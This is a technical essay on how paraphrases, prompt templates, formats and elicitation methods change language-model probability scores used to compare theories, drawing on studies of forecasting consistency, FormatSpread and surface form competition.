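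$$V=-n\log\left[\Bigl(\prod_i f_i\Bigr)^{1/n}+\Bigl(\prod_i(1-f_i)\Bigr)^{1/n}\right].$$

Paleka and colleagues wondered whether $V$ is some kind of variance in log-odds and concluded that it does not seem to be. For small disagreements it comes close, though. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-odds of each forecast and $\bar\ell$ for their average. Expanding the formula to second order gives

$$V\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2,$$

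which is the spread in log-odds weighted by how uncertain the event is. For 0.7 and 0.4 the approximation gives 0.097, against the exact 0.095.

The weight matters when someone applies the measure to theories. With equal priors, theory A has a posterior of 0.88 under wording A1 and 0.12 under A2, so the consistent price is 0.5 and the guaranteed profit is 0.87. If the researcher instead uses the probabilities of the data string, $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-13}$, the profit is only about 0.0001, even though the gap between the wordings is still 4 nats. Both probabilities are so close to zero that a bet on the exact string hardly ever pays. The arbitrage measure should therefore be applied to posteriors, and raw scores should stay in nats.

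### What the arbitrage test found

Paleka and colleagues took forecasting questions from two prediction sites and from news articles. GPT-4o reworded them, and another model call rejected rewordings that did not fit. Each forecaster answered the original and the rewording in separate queries. Each rule was tested on 200 pairs or groups from the prediction sites and 300 from the news. A pair failed if the guaranteed profit was 0.01 or more, roughly what forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 on equivalent questions would give.

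| Forecaster | Questions | Average profit | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prediction sites | 0.07 | 56% |
| o1-mini | News articles | 0.06 | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | News articles | 0.013 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | Synthetic, resolving by 2028 | 0.014 | 37% |

*Paraphrase results from Paleka and colleagues.*

These models are from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the comparison on the news questions is still useful. On those questions o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, failed about twice as often as the simpler GPT-4o mini. Longer reasoning may give the wording more chances to change the answer, but it also leaves more room for random variation. Only repeated runs of the same question could separate the two effects.

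The paper's other measure does make an allowance for noise. It treats a forecaster as someone who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often the event occurred, then asks whether two answers are further apart than such a forecaster's would be. The test statistic is

$$\frac{|f_P-f_Q|}{\sqrt{f_P(1-f_P)+f_Q(1-f_Q)+0.001}},$$

and a pair fails above 0.129. On this test o1-mini failed 61% of the pairs from prediction sites and 56% of those from the news. The figure of 400 is an assumption, however, chosen to roughly match the 0.01 profit threshold, and the paper leaves estimating a given forecaster's actual noise to future work. Anyone who has run the unchanged prompt several times already has that estimate and can use it instead.

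A low inconsistency score on these tests does not show that a model forecasts well. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the paraphrase test perfectly. Across the forecasters, the correlation between paraphrase inconsistency and Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) was 0.57 on the prediction-site questions but only 0.13 on the news questions. Part of any such correlation also arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

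A table of theories and wordings can have the same problem. A model that ignores the theory and scores the data from general knowledge will have no wording error. Adding a row for a plainly wrong theory, such as "The hall lamp never goes out," helps detect this. If its score is about the same as the others, the small spread within each row doesn't show that the model handles rewording well.

### Dutch books in current models

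The Dutch-book tests by Filbry and colleagues cover more recent models and apply a stricter standard. Most combinations of model and rule failed more than half the scenarios when each question had its own chat, but failures were much rarer when the questions shared one. The design of the tests affects how much of the failure rate can be attributed to wording.

The events came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, and the researchers wrote the reformulations. The prompt called the model an expert predictor and asked for exactly one decimal number. Each extensionality scenario had a pair of questions meant to describe the same event. Each scenario for the rule about broader events had a series of six thresholds, such as Nvidia's share price closing below $150, $140 and so on down to $100. Scenarios for the third rule used an event and its negation. Gemini 2.5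 Pro gave a 35% probability to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% to China not doing so, a total of 123%.

That last failure is also a paraphrase failure, because saying that an event has an 88% chance of not happening is another way of giving it a 12% chance of happening. Paleka and colleagues showed that the profit formula for negation is the paraphrase formula with $1-f$ in place of the second forecast. The trader's guaranteed profit on the Taiwan pair is about 0.08, eight times the paper's threshold.

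Filbry and colleagues recorded whether a violation occurred but not its size, reasoning that a bettor with a sure profit can multiply the stakes without limit. They list the models' probabilities for some of the pairs, so the size of the violation can be calculated for those.

| Model | Event | First wording | Second wording | Gap in log-odds | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | India–Pakistan deaths | 3% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.022 |
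| Gemma 4 31B | India–Pakistan deaths | 20% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | India–Pakistan deaths | 20% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Postal ballot rules | 30% | 35% | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Postal ballot rules | 60% | 70% | 0.44 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Postal ballot rules | 70% | 60% | 0.44 | 0.011 |

*Probabilities from Filbry and colleagues; gaps and profits calculated from them.*

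These examples illustrate failures, so they don't show how models score a typical pair. The first three rows seem to be errors caused by wording. The two questions ask whether a conflict between India and Pakistan will cause "at least 1,000 deaths" and whether the death toll will "reach four figures". These mean the same thing, but Gemini's odds more than tripled between them.

The ballot questions are a worse test. One is whether courts will block restrictions on postal ballots, and the other is whether courts will strike them down. A judge can block a rule for a few months with a temporary order and later uphold it, so blocking is the broader event and should be at least as probable. Qwen's 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down is coherent, yet it counts as a violation. Gemini and Gemma gave striking down the higher probability, which is incoherent because blocking is the broader event,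 not because the two questions mean the same thing.

At least three more of the ten extensionality pairs also differ in meaning. Nvidia's shares can dip under $100 during the day without closing below it. The S&P 500 is not the whole US stock market. A Starship might refuel in orbit from something other than a second Starship. A strict check like those used to build paraphrase sets would have caught these pairs. The failure rate for extensionality therefore partly reflects differences in meaning.

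It also includes some chance. Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness, and treated any deviation as a violation. As the 0.30 and 0.35 example showed, identical questions could fail such a test quite often. The samples are also small. With ten scenarios per rule, five failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 19% to 81%.

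Filbry and colleagues interpret the improvement within a shared chat as evidence that models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that persists from one chat to the next. On the extensionality test, the improvement could also occur because a model that can see its first answer only has to notice that the second question is the same and repeat the number. That skill is useful for an agent keeping track of its own beliefs. But putting all the wordings into a single prompt would not measure the wording error, because every score would depend on the wordings that came before it.

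### Changing words and changing syntax

The studies described so far changed whole questions at once. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed words and sentence structure separately and measured how each affected accuracy on three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, SQuAD has questions whose answers appear in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA has questions about clinical cases, with answers scored against medical guidelines.

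Llama 3.3 70B made the word changes by replacing words with synonyms. For the syntactic changes, a parser found the main parts of each sentence, rules determined which transformations could apply (active to passive, for instance), and Llama carried one out. The team then ran 23 models on the original and altered versions at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, which removes most of the run-to-run noise that complicates the forecasting studies.

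On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average and syntactic changes by 1.64. The two effects were closer in size on SQuAD. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.1 points of exact-match accuracy with synonyms and 3.0 with syntactic changes, while Gemma 3 1B lost more with syntactic changes than with synonyms. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, most changes lowered scores by less than 2 points, and a few models improved slightly with syntactic changes.

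Bigger models were not reliably sturdier. The table takes three families of open models on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%.

| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost, new words | Points lost, new syntax | Share of above-chance accuracy lost, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 17% |
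| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 16% |

*Accuracy and losses from Kostić and colleagues; the last column calculated from them.*

The larger Llama and Gemma models lost more raw points, partly because they started further above chance. Llama 3.2 1B, which started barely above chance, lost only 0.9 points. As a share of their above-chance scores, the larger Llama and Qwen models lost somewhat less than the smaller ones, while the loss was about the same across Gemma sizes. Kostić and colleagues concluded that the relation between size and robustness depends on the task.

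The synonym result probably overstates sensitivity to wording, because some of the 7.72 points must come from lost meaning. In the paper's example, a question about Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", which the synonym step changes to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The model was told to preserve specialist terms, but it changed the names of psychological theories, and a student who had read Maslow might hesitate over the new versions too. Anyone rewording scientific theories should keep a list of terms that must not change and vary only the ordinary words around them.

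A fall in accuracy can also understate how much rewording changes a model's answers. If a rewording turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 1.6 points although 8.4% of the answers changed. Similarly, the average score for a set of theories can hardly move while individual rankings flip in both directions, so reporting only the average would be a mistake.

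Kostić and colleagues also compared the ranking of models before and after rewording, and both kinds of change altered the ranking on the more complex tasks. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. They call two rankings strictly equivalent if tau is above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it is above 0.8. Without ties, tau equals one minus twice the share of pairs that changed order, so these cut-offs correspond to 5% and 10% of pairs reversing. Tau also works for comparing the rankings of a long list of theories scored under two sets of wordings, but it is too coarse to be much use for a short list. Three theories make only three pairs, so one reversal lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

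### From these results to a score in nats

These studies measured stated probabilities or accuracy, whereas a theory's score is the log-probability of data. They suggest that rewording will change a theory's score, that new words will usually change it more than new syntax, and that using a larger model won't eliminate the problem. They don't show how large the wording error in a score will be.

The listed forecasting pairs differ by roughly 0.2 to 1.3 nats of log-odds, but rewording could move log-probability scores by less or more than that. It could be less because models tend to state round percentages, and the step from 10% to 20% is 0.8 nats, so a slight shift in a model's estimate can produce a large jump in the stated figure. Token log-probabilities have no such steps. It could be more because a log-probability also depends on the exact words of the report, not only on the event.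 Asking for a probability would probably never have revealed the clash between "9 p.m." and "nine" in the lamp example.

The only dependable estimate of how much rewording moves a score is one measured on the model, theories and data in question, and measuring it takes little compute. Five theories in ten wordings each, scored separately against fifty observations, require 2,500 scorings, plus repeats of a sample. If the spread is large, the researcher can look for its source by rewriting the observations once, here with "9 p.m." in place of "nine", and scoring the whole table again. If the gap between A1 and A2 then shrinks or changes sign, it came from vocabulary the theory shares with the observations. If it stays at 4 nats, the model is probably treating the two wordings as different claims about the lamp, and the researcher should check the paraphrases before attributing the gap to a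 fault in the model.

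## Measuring the effect of templates, formats and the way the question is put

A prompt consists of the theory's wording and a template, which a researcher usually picks at the start and uses for every theory. An unlucky choice of template affects the whole comparison, and rewording the theories will not reveal it. To measure the template's effect, the researcher keeps each theory in a single wording, changes the template and scores every theory again.

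### Building a set of templates

A simple template for the lamp example puts "Theory:" before the theory and, on a new line, "Observation:" before the observation. Five parts of it are easy to vary.

| Part | Baseline | Variant | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | Colon and space | Dash, or a new line | A stray space can change how the next word splits into tokens |
| Casing | Theory | THEORY | Little that a reader would notice |
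| Field name | Theory | Hypothesis | Some names suggest how far to trust the text |
| Order of data | By date | Shuffled | Hides real trends from night to night |
| Answer words | on, off | lit, dark | Favours a theory that contains the same word |

*Invented examples.*

Field names need as much care as synonyms in a paraphrase set. "Hypothesis" can replace "Theory", but "Fact" or "Rumour" would indicate how credible the next sentence is, so the score should change. When the data are labels from a fixed list, changing the answer words rewords the data, so only the differences between the theories' scores should stay the same.

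Three separators, two casings, three field names, two orders and two pairs of answer words combine to make 72 templates. Changing one part at a time from a baseline takes eight templates, but misses effects that appear only when two parts change together. A random sample of about twenty from the full grid is a reasonable compromise, as long as every theory is scored with the same twenty.

### FormatSpread

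*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of grid into a search procedure called FormatSpread. It starts from a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats. A basic field has a label such as "Passage", a separator and a slot for text. The rules can change the separator, the casing of the label, the space between fields and the numbering of list items. They never replace a label with a synonym, so the request has the same wording in every format. Other rules exclude layouts that nobody would write and ensure that if two separators match in the original format, they change together.

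FormatSpread then looks for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy on a task. The gap between the two is the spread. Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model calls, so Sclar and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs:

1. Give each format a probability distribution over its accuracy.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
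3. Run that format on a small batch of new questions and update its distribution with the numbers right and wrong.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then pick the lowest draws instead, to find the worst format.

To find the best format, Thompson sampling draws a plausible accuracy for each format, based on the results so far, and tests the format with the highest draw next. Formats that start badly seldom produce the highest draw, so the search uses few questions on them. With 51,200 calls, Thompson sampling estimated the spread (the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats) to within 1 accuracy point, compared with 4 points when the calls were divided equally among the formats.

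Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each tested with ten random prompt formats, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Some of the gaps came from a single small change to the format.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
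|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Remove the space after a double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Put the labels in lower case instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

*Selected results from Sclar and colleagues, each on a different task.*

No format worked well in general, and one that suited one model often did badly with another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the result reversed by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time. Improving a format step by step did not work either. In chains of three formats, each one small change from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily about a third of the time, as expected by chance.

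These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the 76-point gap can't be used to predict the gap in current systems. Newer work has mostly varied the instructions rather than the separators, with mixed results. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that adding an instruction changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as rerunning the prompt unchanged, but changed Llama 4 Scout's much more.

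FormatSpread needs some changes before it suits theory scores. It measures spread as the best score minus the worst, which grows with the number of formats tried. Sclar and colleagues expected about 17% of tasks to gain at least 5 points of spread when the sample went from 10 formats to 20. A standard deviation over a fixed random sample of templates is therefore easier to compare between studies. The search for the best and worst formats is also unnecessary on a small scale, since testing five theories in twenty templates with fifty observations takes only 5,000 scorings.

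Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy was less sensitive to format when they ranked the permitted answers by probability than when they graded the opening words of the model's reply. Under ranking, 11% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, and under grading, 24% did.

### Why a template changes the prediction

Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a prompt's format from the last hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The classifier picked the right one of ten formats at least 98% of the time on every task.

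Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of how such a trace affects the output. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states produced by two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y\mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0).$$

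The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how fast the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the change is at most

$$\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank in the later layers, but the distance between the two hidden states grew from nearly 0 to about 70, and the limit grew too. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, where pictures of the same class move closer together through much of the network. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, which makes equal predictions hard to guarantee.

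This explains why large changes are possible, but not why they happen. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the tangent approximation predicts no change in the log-probability, however far apart the states are. The approximation is also reliable only for small differences, and a difference of 70 may not be small enough. Some evidence does support the account. Within each family, models with a higher average limit were more likely to get a question right under one template and wrong under another.

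Liu and Chu also tested the cause directly by running two equivalent prompts through a model, copying a hidden state from the second run into the first at a chosen layer, and letting the first run continue. On a science exam, Qwen1.5-4B's log-probability for the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between equivalent prompts. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the model cut this to 1.66, and copying three-quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73. Some of this reduction follows from the design, because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the runs can diverge again.

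The 2.49 is more useful here than an accuracy figure because it is measured in log-probability, like a theory's score. In nats, it corresponds to a factor of about 12 in the probability of a single token, the letter of the right answer. But all 11 models in the study had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the figure may overstate the effect in larger models.

In most cases, extra spaces, wrong capitals and stray punctuation moved the hidden states further than replacing one to three words with synonyms did, and typing errors moved them further still. This doesn't conflict with the finding by Kostić and colleagues that synonyms lowered accuracy more than changes of syntax did, because they measured accuracy rather than shifts in hidden states.

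Liu and Chu fitted a regression to predict the correct answer's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) from the template and the question. The template explained more of the variation than the question did in every model except GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

Two features of the test make this less alarming for theory comparison. First, some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:" and others end straight after the last option, where a letter is a much less natural next token, so a model that predicts text should give the letter different probabilities in the two cases. Second, only the differences between logits matter. Adding the same amount to every token's logit changes no probabilities, and a template that makes all four answer letters equally more likely doesn't change the preferred answer. A theory comparison depends on the effects that differ between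 the candidates.

### When a template effect cancels

A theory's score can be split into an overall level $\mu$, a part $a(t)$ that depends only on the template, a part $b(T)$ that depends only on the theory, and a remainder $c(T,t)$ for effects that a template has on one theory and not another:

$$S(T,t)=\mu+a(t)+b(T)+c(T,t).$$

For two theories scored in the same template, the first two parts drop out of the log Bayes factor:

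$$S_A-S_B=\bigl[b(A)-b(B)\bigr]+\bigl[c(A,t)-c(B,t)\bigr].$$

A template can therefore shift every score by 10 nats without changing the comparison, while another that shifts a single theory's score by 3 nats can reverse it. The table shows both effects in the lamp example, with theory A (the timer) in its first wording, theory B (the last person out) and the same observation throughout.

| Template | A | B | Log Bayes factor, A over B | Posterior of A |
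|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −9 | −11 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Labels in capitals | −11 | −13 | +2 | 0.88 |
| "Diary" instead of "Observation" | −12 | −11 | −1 | 0.27 |
| "Background" instead of "Theory" | −10 | −11 | +1 | 0.73 |

*All figures invented for illustration, with equal priors.*

Capitals lower both theories' scores by 2 nats, so the Bayes factor doesn't change. The label "Diary" lowers the timer theory's score by 3 nats and leaves the score of the last-person-out theory unchanged, perhaps because diaries are mostly about what people do. If the observation really came from a diary, the label is information about the source, and the researcher should have included it from the start. If the researcher only wanted a different label, the 3-nat change is error. "Background" halves the gap between the theories, as if the model were relying less on the sentence after that label. The same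 theory is still favored, but the odds fall from 7.4 to 2.7.

The spread in the individual scores says little about the error in the comparison, so researchers should calculate the spread of the difference. Across the four templates, A's scores have a variance of 1.67, B's a variance of 1, and the log Bayes factor a variance of 2. A useful summary is

$$R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t(S_A-S_B)}{\operatorname{Var}_t(S_A)+\operatorname{Var}_t(S_B)},$$

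which is 0 if the template effects cancel completely, 1 if they are unrelated, and more than 1 if they tend to push the theories in opposite directions. Here it is 0.75, so most of the template variance survives. Averaging over templates can reduce what survives.

Even a shift that is the same for every theory cancels only if both theories are scored in the same template. It doesn't cancel if a researcher scores a new theory in a new template and reuses the old theory's score from an earlier template. The shift also affects any rule that accepts theories scoring above a fixed threshold, and any comparison in which only one side comes from the language model, such as a test against words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

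### Scoring the data or scoring the answer

The cancellation argument relies on scoring the same string under every theory. But if researchers list the theories as A and B, ask which is right and compare the probabilities of the two letters, they are scoring different strings. If the template makes "A" more likely than "B" regardless of the evidence, that bias becomes part of the odds.

In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021), Min, Lewis and colleagues compared two ways of classifying a text, such as a review. The usual (direct) method takes the probability of each label given the text. The noisy channel method takes the probability of the text given each label, as a theory score does. With a few labelled examples, the channel method was more accurate, which they attributed to its stability, meaning lower variance and better worst-case accuracy.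 They used models of the GPT-2 generation and measured accuracy, so the work doesn't show that the likelihoods were right. A channel model also has to account for every word of the text, including those unrelated to the label, which is how the word "nine" decided the lamp example.

The number of decimal places in a numerical observation also changes its score. *LLM Processes* (Requeima et al., 2024) builds probability distributions over numbers from a language model's token probabilities, and the layout of the numbers was one of its design choices. Suppose a lamp went out 0.4 minutes after nine. Written as "0.40", the same measurement covers an interval a tenth as wide, so its probability should be about ten times smaller, a loss of $\ln 10$ or 2.3 nats. Adding 2.3 nats for each extra decimal place puts the two on one scale by turning the probability of an interval into a density. If the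 theories spread their probability fairly evenly over the last digit, the loss is the same for all of them and cancels when they are compared. It might not cancel if one theory's text says "within 0.50 minutes", which makes the model more likely to write two decimals.

The space or new line after a number also needs to be scored, because it marks where the number ends. Otherwise, the probability of "0.4" includes the probability of "0.45" and every other longer number that begins with "0.4".

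### One observation at a time, or all together

With several observations, a researcher can score each one in its own prompt or put them all in a single prompt. The two totals are

$$\sum_i\log p(d_i\mid t,T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\log p(d_i\mid d_{1:i-1},t,T).$$

If the theory fixes the probability of each outcome, a coherent model gives the same total whether the outcomes are scored separately or together. If the theory leaves something unknown, the total from scoring them together is the right one. For example, suppose a theory says that a timer turns the lamp off at nine on some fixed share of nights, with every share equally likely beforehand, and the lamp then goes off at nine on ten nights in a row. Scored separately, each night has probability 1/2, so the record has probability 1/1,024. Scored together, each success makes the next more likely (1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4), and the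 record has probability 1/11. Separate scoring would wrongly count this difference of 4.5 nats against the theory.

Scoring all the observations together has a different risk, because the earlier ones can make the later ones easy to predict under any theory. After ten reports that the lamp went out at nine, a language model will probably predict an eleventh, whichever theory the prompt began with, since text often repeats itself. The later observations then add little to the Bayes factor, even when one of the theories gives no reason to expect nine o'clock.

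In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value at other locations. They used either one prompt per location (pointwise) or one prompt for all the locations (joint), in which each answer also depends on the answers before it. They took 50 samples in each condition at temperature 1. The joint answers formed smoother curves but fitted the observed points and the stated type of function less well. Pointwise answers responded more to the prompt. A warning that many functions could fit the data widened the spread of pointwise predictions, mainly where the data left the most uncertainty, and had a much weaker effect on the joint ones.

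One study that tested a warning in the prompt also tried an irrelevant one, about the colour, texture and smell of food, to check that the warning worked through its content. In the pointwise version, the predictions with the irrelevant warning stayed close to those from the plain prompt. A template test for theories can include a similar irrelevant sentence as a control. If that sentence changes the Bayes factor as much as a real instruction does, the instruction's content is probably not the cause.

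Question format also affected decisions when Lei and Cooper used models to choose which settings to try next in optimisation problems. Qwen3.5-397B found good settings soonest with pointwise questions when tuning a machine-learning program, and GPT-5.4 also got its best results with pointwise questions when designing a battery electrode.

Lei and Cooper's case against joint questions doesn't fully apply to theory scoring. A model answering a joint question conditions on its own earlier answers, so one bad answer can make the next one worse. When it scores a record of observations, the earlier values are real data. But Lei and Cooper's findings on order are relevant to joint scoring. When they revealed the same points in different orders, the models' confidence in their numbers dipped and then recovered, and the dip came earlier if the most informative points came first. The final result could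 also depend on the order, whereas a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model for unknown functions) ends in the same state whatever the order.

If a theory treats all nights alike, its joint score for the observations should be the same in any order. A researcher can measure order error by shuffling the observations ten times and taking the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor. Lei and Cooper asked for predictions at the same precision as the examples, so that differences in format would not look like uncertainty about the function. A scoring study should fix its number format for the same reason.

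### The way the question is put

When the score is a probability stated by the model, the instruction is part of the template. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, in four medical settings. In a second version of the prompt, they also told the model that its answer would be graded by squared error and asked for its best estimate. This addition should not affect a forecaster who already gives honest probabilities, because reporting what one believes is the best strategy under squared error. Each model answered about 200 cases per setting, five times each.

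| Model | Spread under the unchanged prompt | Gap between the two prompts | Gap expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.156 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.136 |
| All four | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.136 |

*Spread (standard deviation) and gap (root mean square) from Yamin and colleagues, averaged over the four settings; the last column is the spread times the square root of 2.*

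The overall gap of 0.123 is smaller than noise alone would produce if the runs were independent. The difference between two noisy answers varies more than either answer does, so with a spread of 0.097, an instruction that did nothing would still give a gap of about 1.4 times that, or 0.136. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly exceeds its noise level. Subtracting its squared noise from its squared gap and taking the square root leaves an instruction effect of about 0.17.

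In both GPT-5 rows, the typical gap is smaller than the spread of one prompt's answers, which couldn't happen if the runs were independent. Either the paired runs were related or the two columns measure slightly different things, so small differences between the columns aren't worth interpreting.

A shift of 0.123 in probability is a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. From 0.50 to 0.623 it is 0.5 nats, and from 0.05 to 0.173 it is 1.4 nats. Researchers comparing theories should therefore convert stated probabilities to log-odds before calculating the spread.

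In another version of the prompt, Yamin and colleagues told the model that its answers would be scored by absolute error. Under that rule, the best answer is 1 if the model thinks a condition is more likely than not, and 0 if it thinks the condition is less likely. A model that moved its answers towards 0 and 1 after reading this would be following the instruction correctly. Similar-looking instructions can therefore have different best answers.

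In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes with borderline evidence that their activity differed between lung tumours and lymph nodes, and asked them to choose the 20 most likely to be real findings. One prompt told them to use both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence. The other told them to go mainly by size and use the evidence to break ties. Each prompt ran ten times at temperature 0, and the lists hardly changed between runs of the same prompt.

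GPT-5.2's lists from the two prompts shared 17 of their 20 genes, Gemini's shared 3 and Claude's shared all 20. The paper reports these overlaps as Jaccard scores of 0.74, 0.08 and 1.00 (the number of shared genes divided by the number of different genes in both lists together). Two random lists of 20 from 127 genes would share about 3, so Gemini's overlap was about what chance would predict.

Riasat treats this as sensitivity to minor wording, while acknowledging that the two prompts differ in emphasis. They differ more than that, because they set different ranking rules. In an earlier task with almost the same instruction as the first prompt, Gemini's list exactly matched a ranking by statistical evidence. If it did the same here and then switched to ranking by size when told to, a small overlap could be the right result. Claude's perfect agreement could be a worse sign, because a model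 can easily give consistent answers without using the data. In the earlier task, Claude's list shared no genes with the reference ranking, and in another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

Repeating the prompts at temperature 0 could not have revealed any of this, because each prompt was stable by itself. A fairer test of wording would compare the first prompt with the earlier instruction, since both specify the same balance of size and evidence. Two instructions belong in the same set only if a careful person would give the same answer following either one, and this check also works for a theory-scoring template.

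## Averaging over wordings, and which average to take

A researcher who has scored each theory in several wordings still needs one number per theory. The researcher can average the scores in several ways, and in the lamp example the choice of average changes which theory scores highest. How to combine the probabilities also depends on whether the wordings express the outcome or the theory.

### Adding probabilities and mixing predictions

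The probabilities of different wordings of an outcome add, because only one wording can come next. Suppose that, after the timer theory, a model gives probability 0.0003 to the sentence "The lamp went out at nine" and 0.0002 to "At nine the lamp went out". Both sentences report the same event, so the event has a probability of at least 0.0005.

Wordings of a theory are alternative contexts. After each of them, the model spreads a full probability of 1 over everything that could follow. If the lamp has a 0.9 chance of going off after A1 and a 0.9 chance after A2, adding the two gives 1.8, which isn't a probability. The predictions have to be mixed with weights $q_w$ that sum to 1:

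$$p(D\mid T)=\sum_w q_w\,p(D\mid t,w).$$

With $W$ wordings and no reason to prefer any of them, each weight is $1/W$. When an event $e$ has several possible reports $s$ and the theory has several wordings, the two rules combine:

$$p(e\mid T)=\sum_w q_w\sum_s p(s\mid t,w).$$

Summing the probabilities of different wordings makes sense if the researcher watched the lamp and wrote the sentence herself, since other sentences would have reported what she saw just as well. If the sentence comes from somebody's diary and the hypotheses are partly about the diarist, the choice of words is also data, so the researcher should use only the probability of the actual string.

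### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem with the wording of the scored answer. Different strings for the same thing compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a correct answer can score below a wrong one because its synonyms take most of it. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model gives more probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, and that leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

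In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) paraphrased each candidate answer by translating it into another language and back, then summed the probabilities of the different versions. In one question, about a man who had practised for his driving test for months, the correct answer "devoted" got 0.04, while its paraphrases "dedicated", "commitment" and "dedication" got 0.94, 0.11 and 0.39. These probabilities sum to more than 1, so each was presumably normalised separately against the other options. Phrasing each answer in several ways improved the calibration of their GPT-2-generation models.

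A sum over a list of paraphrases is only a lower bound, because no list is complete. Outcomes with many everyday phrasings lose the most to the ones left out. Holtzman and colleagues avoided the list by dividing out how common the answer string is anyway:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short stock phrase typical of the task, such as "because". The correction removes the penalty on strings that are rare in every context. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

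By Bayes' rule, a corrected score with the plain probability $P(y)$ as its denominator ranks answers in the same order as $P(x\mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. Theory scores already have this form, so a rare wording of a theory doesn't lose probability to more common synonyms. Surface form competition between wordings of the data sentence can still distort the score, as it did in the lamp example.

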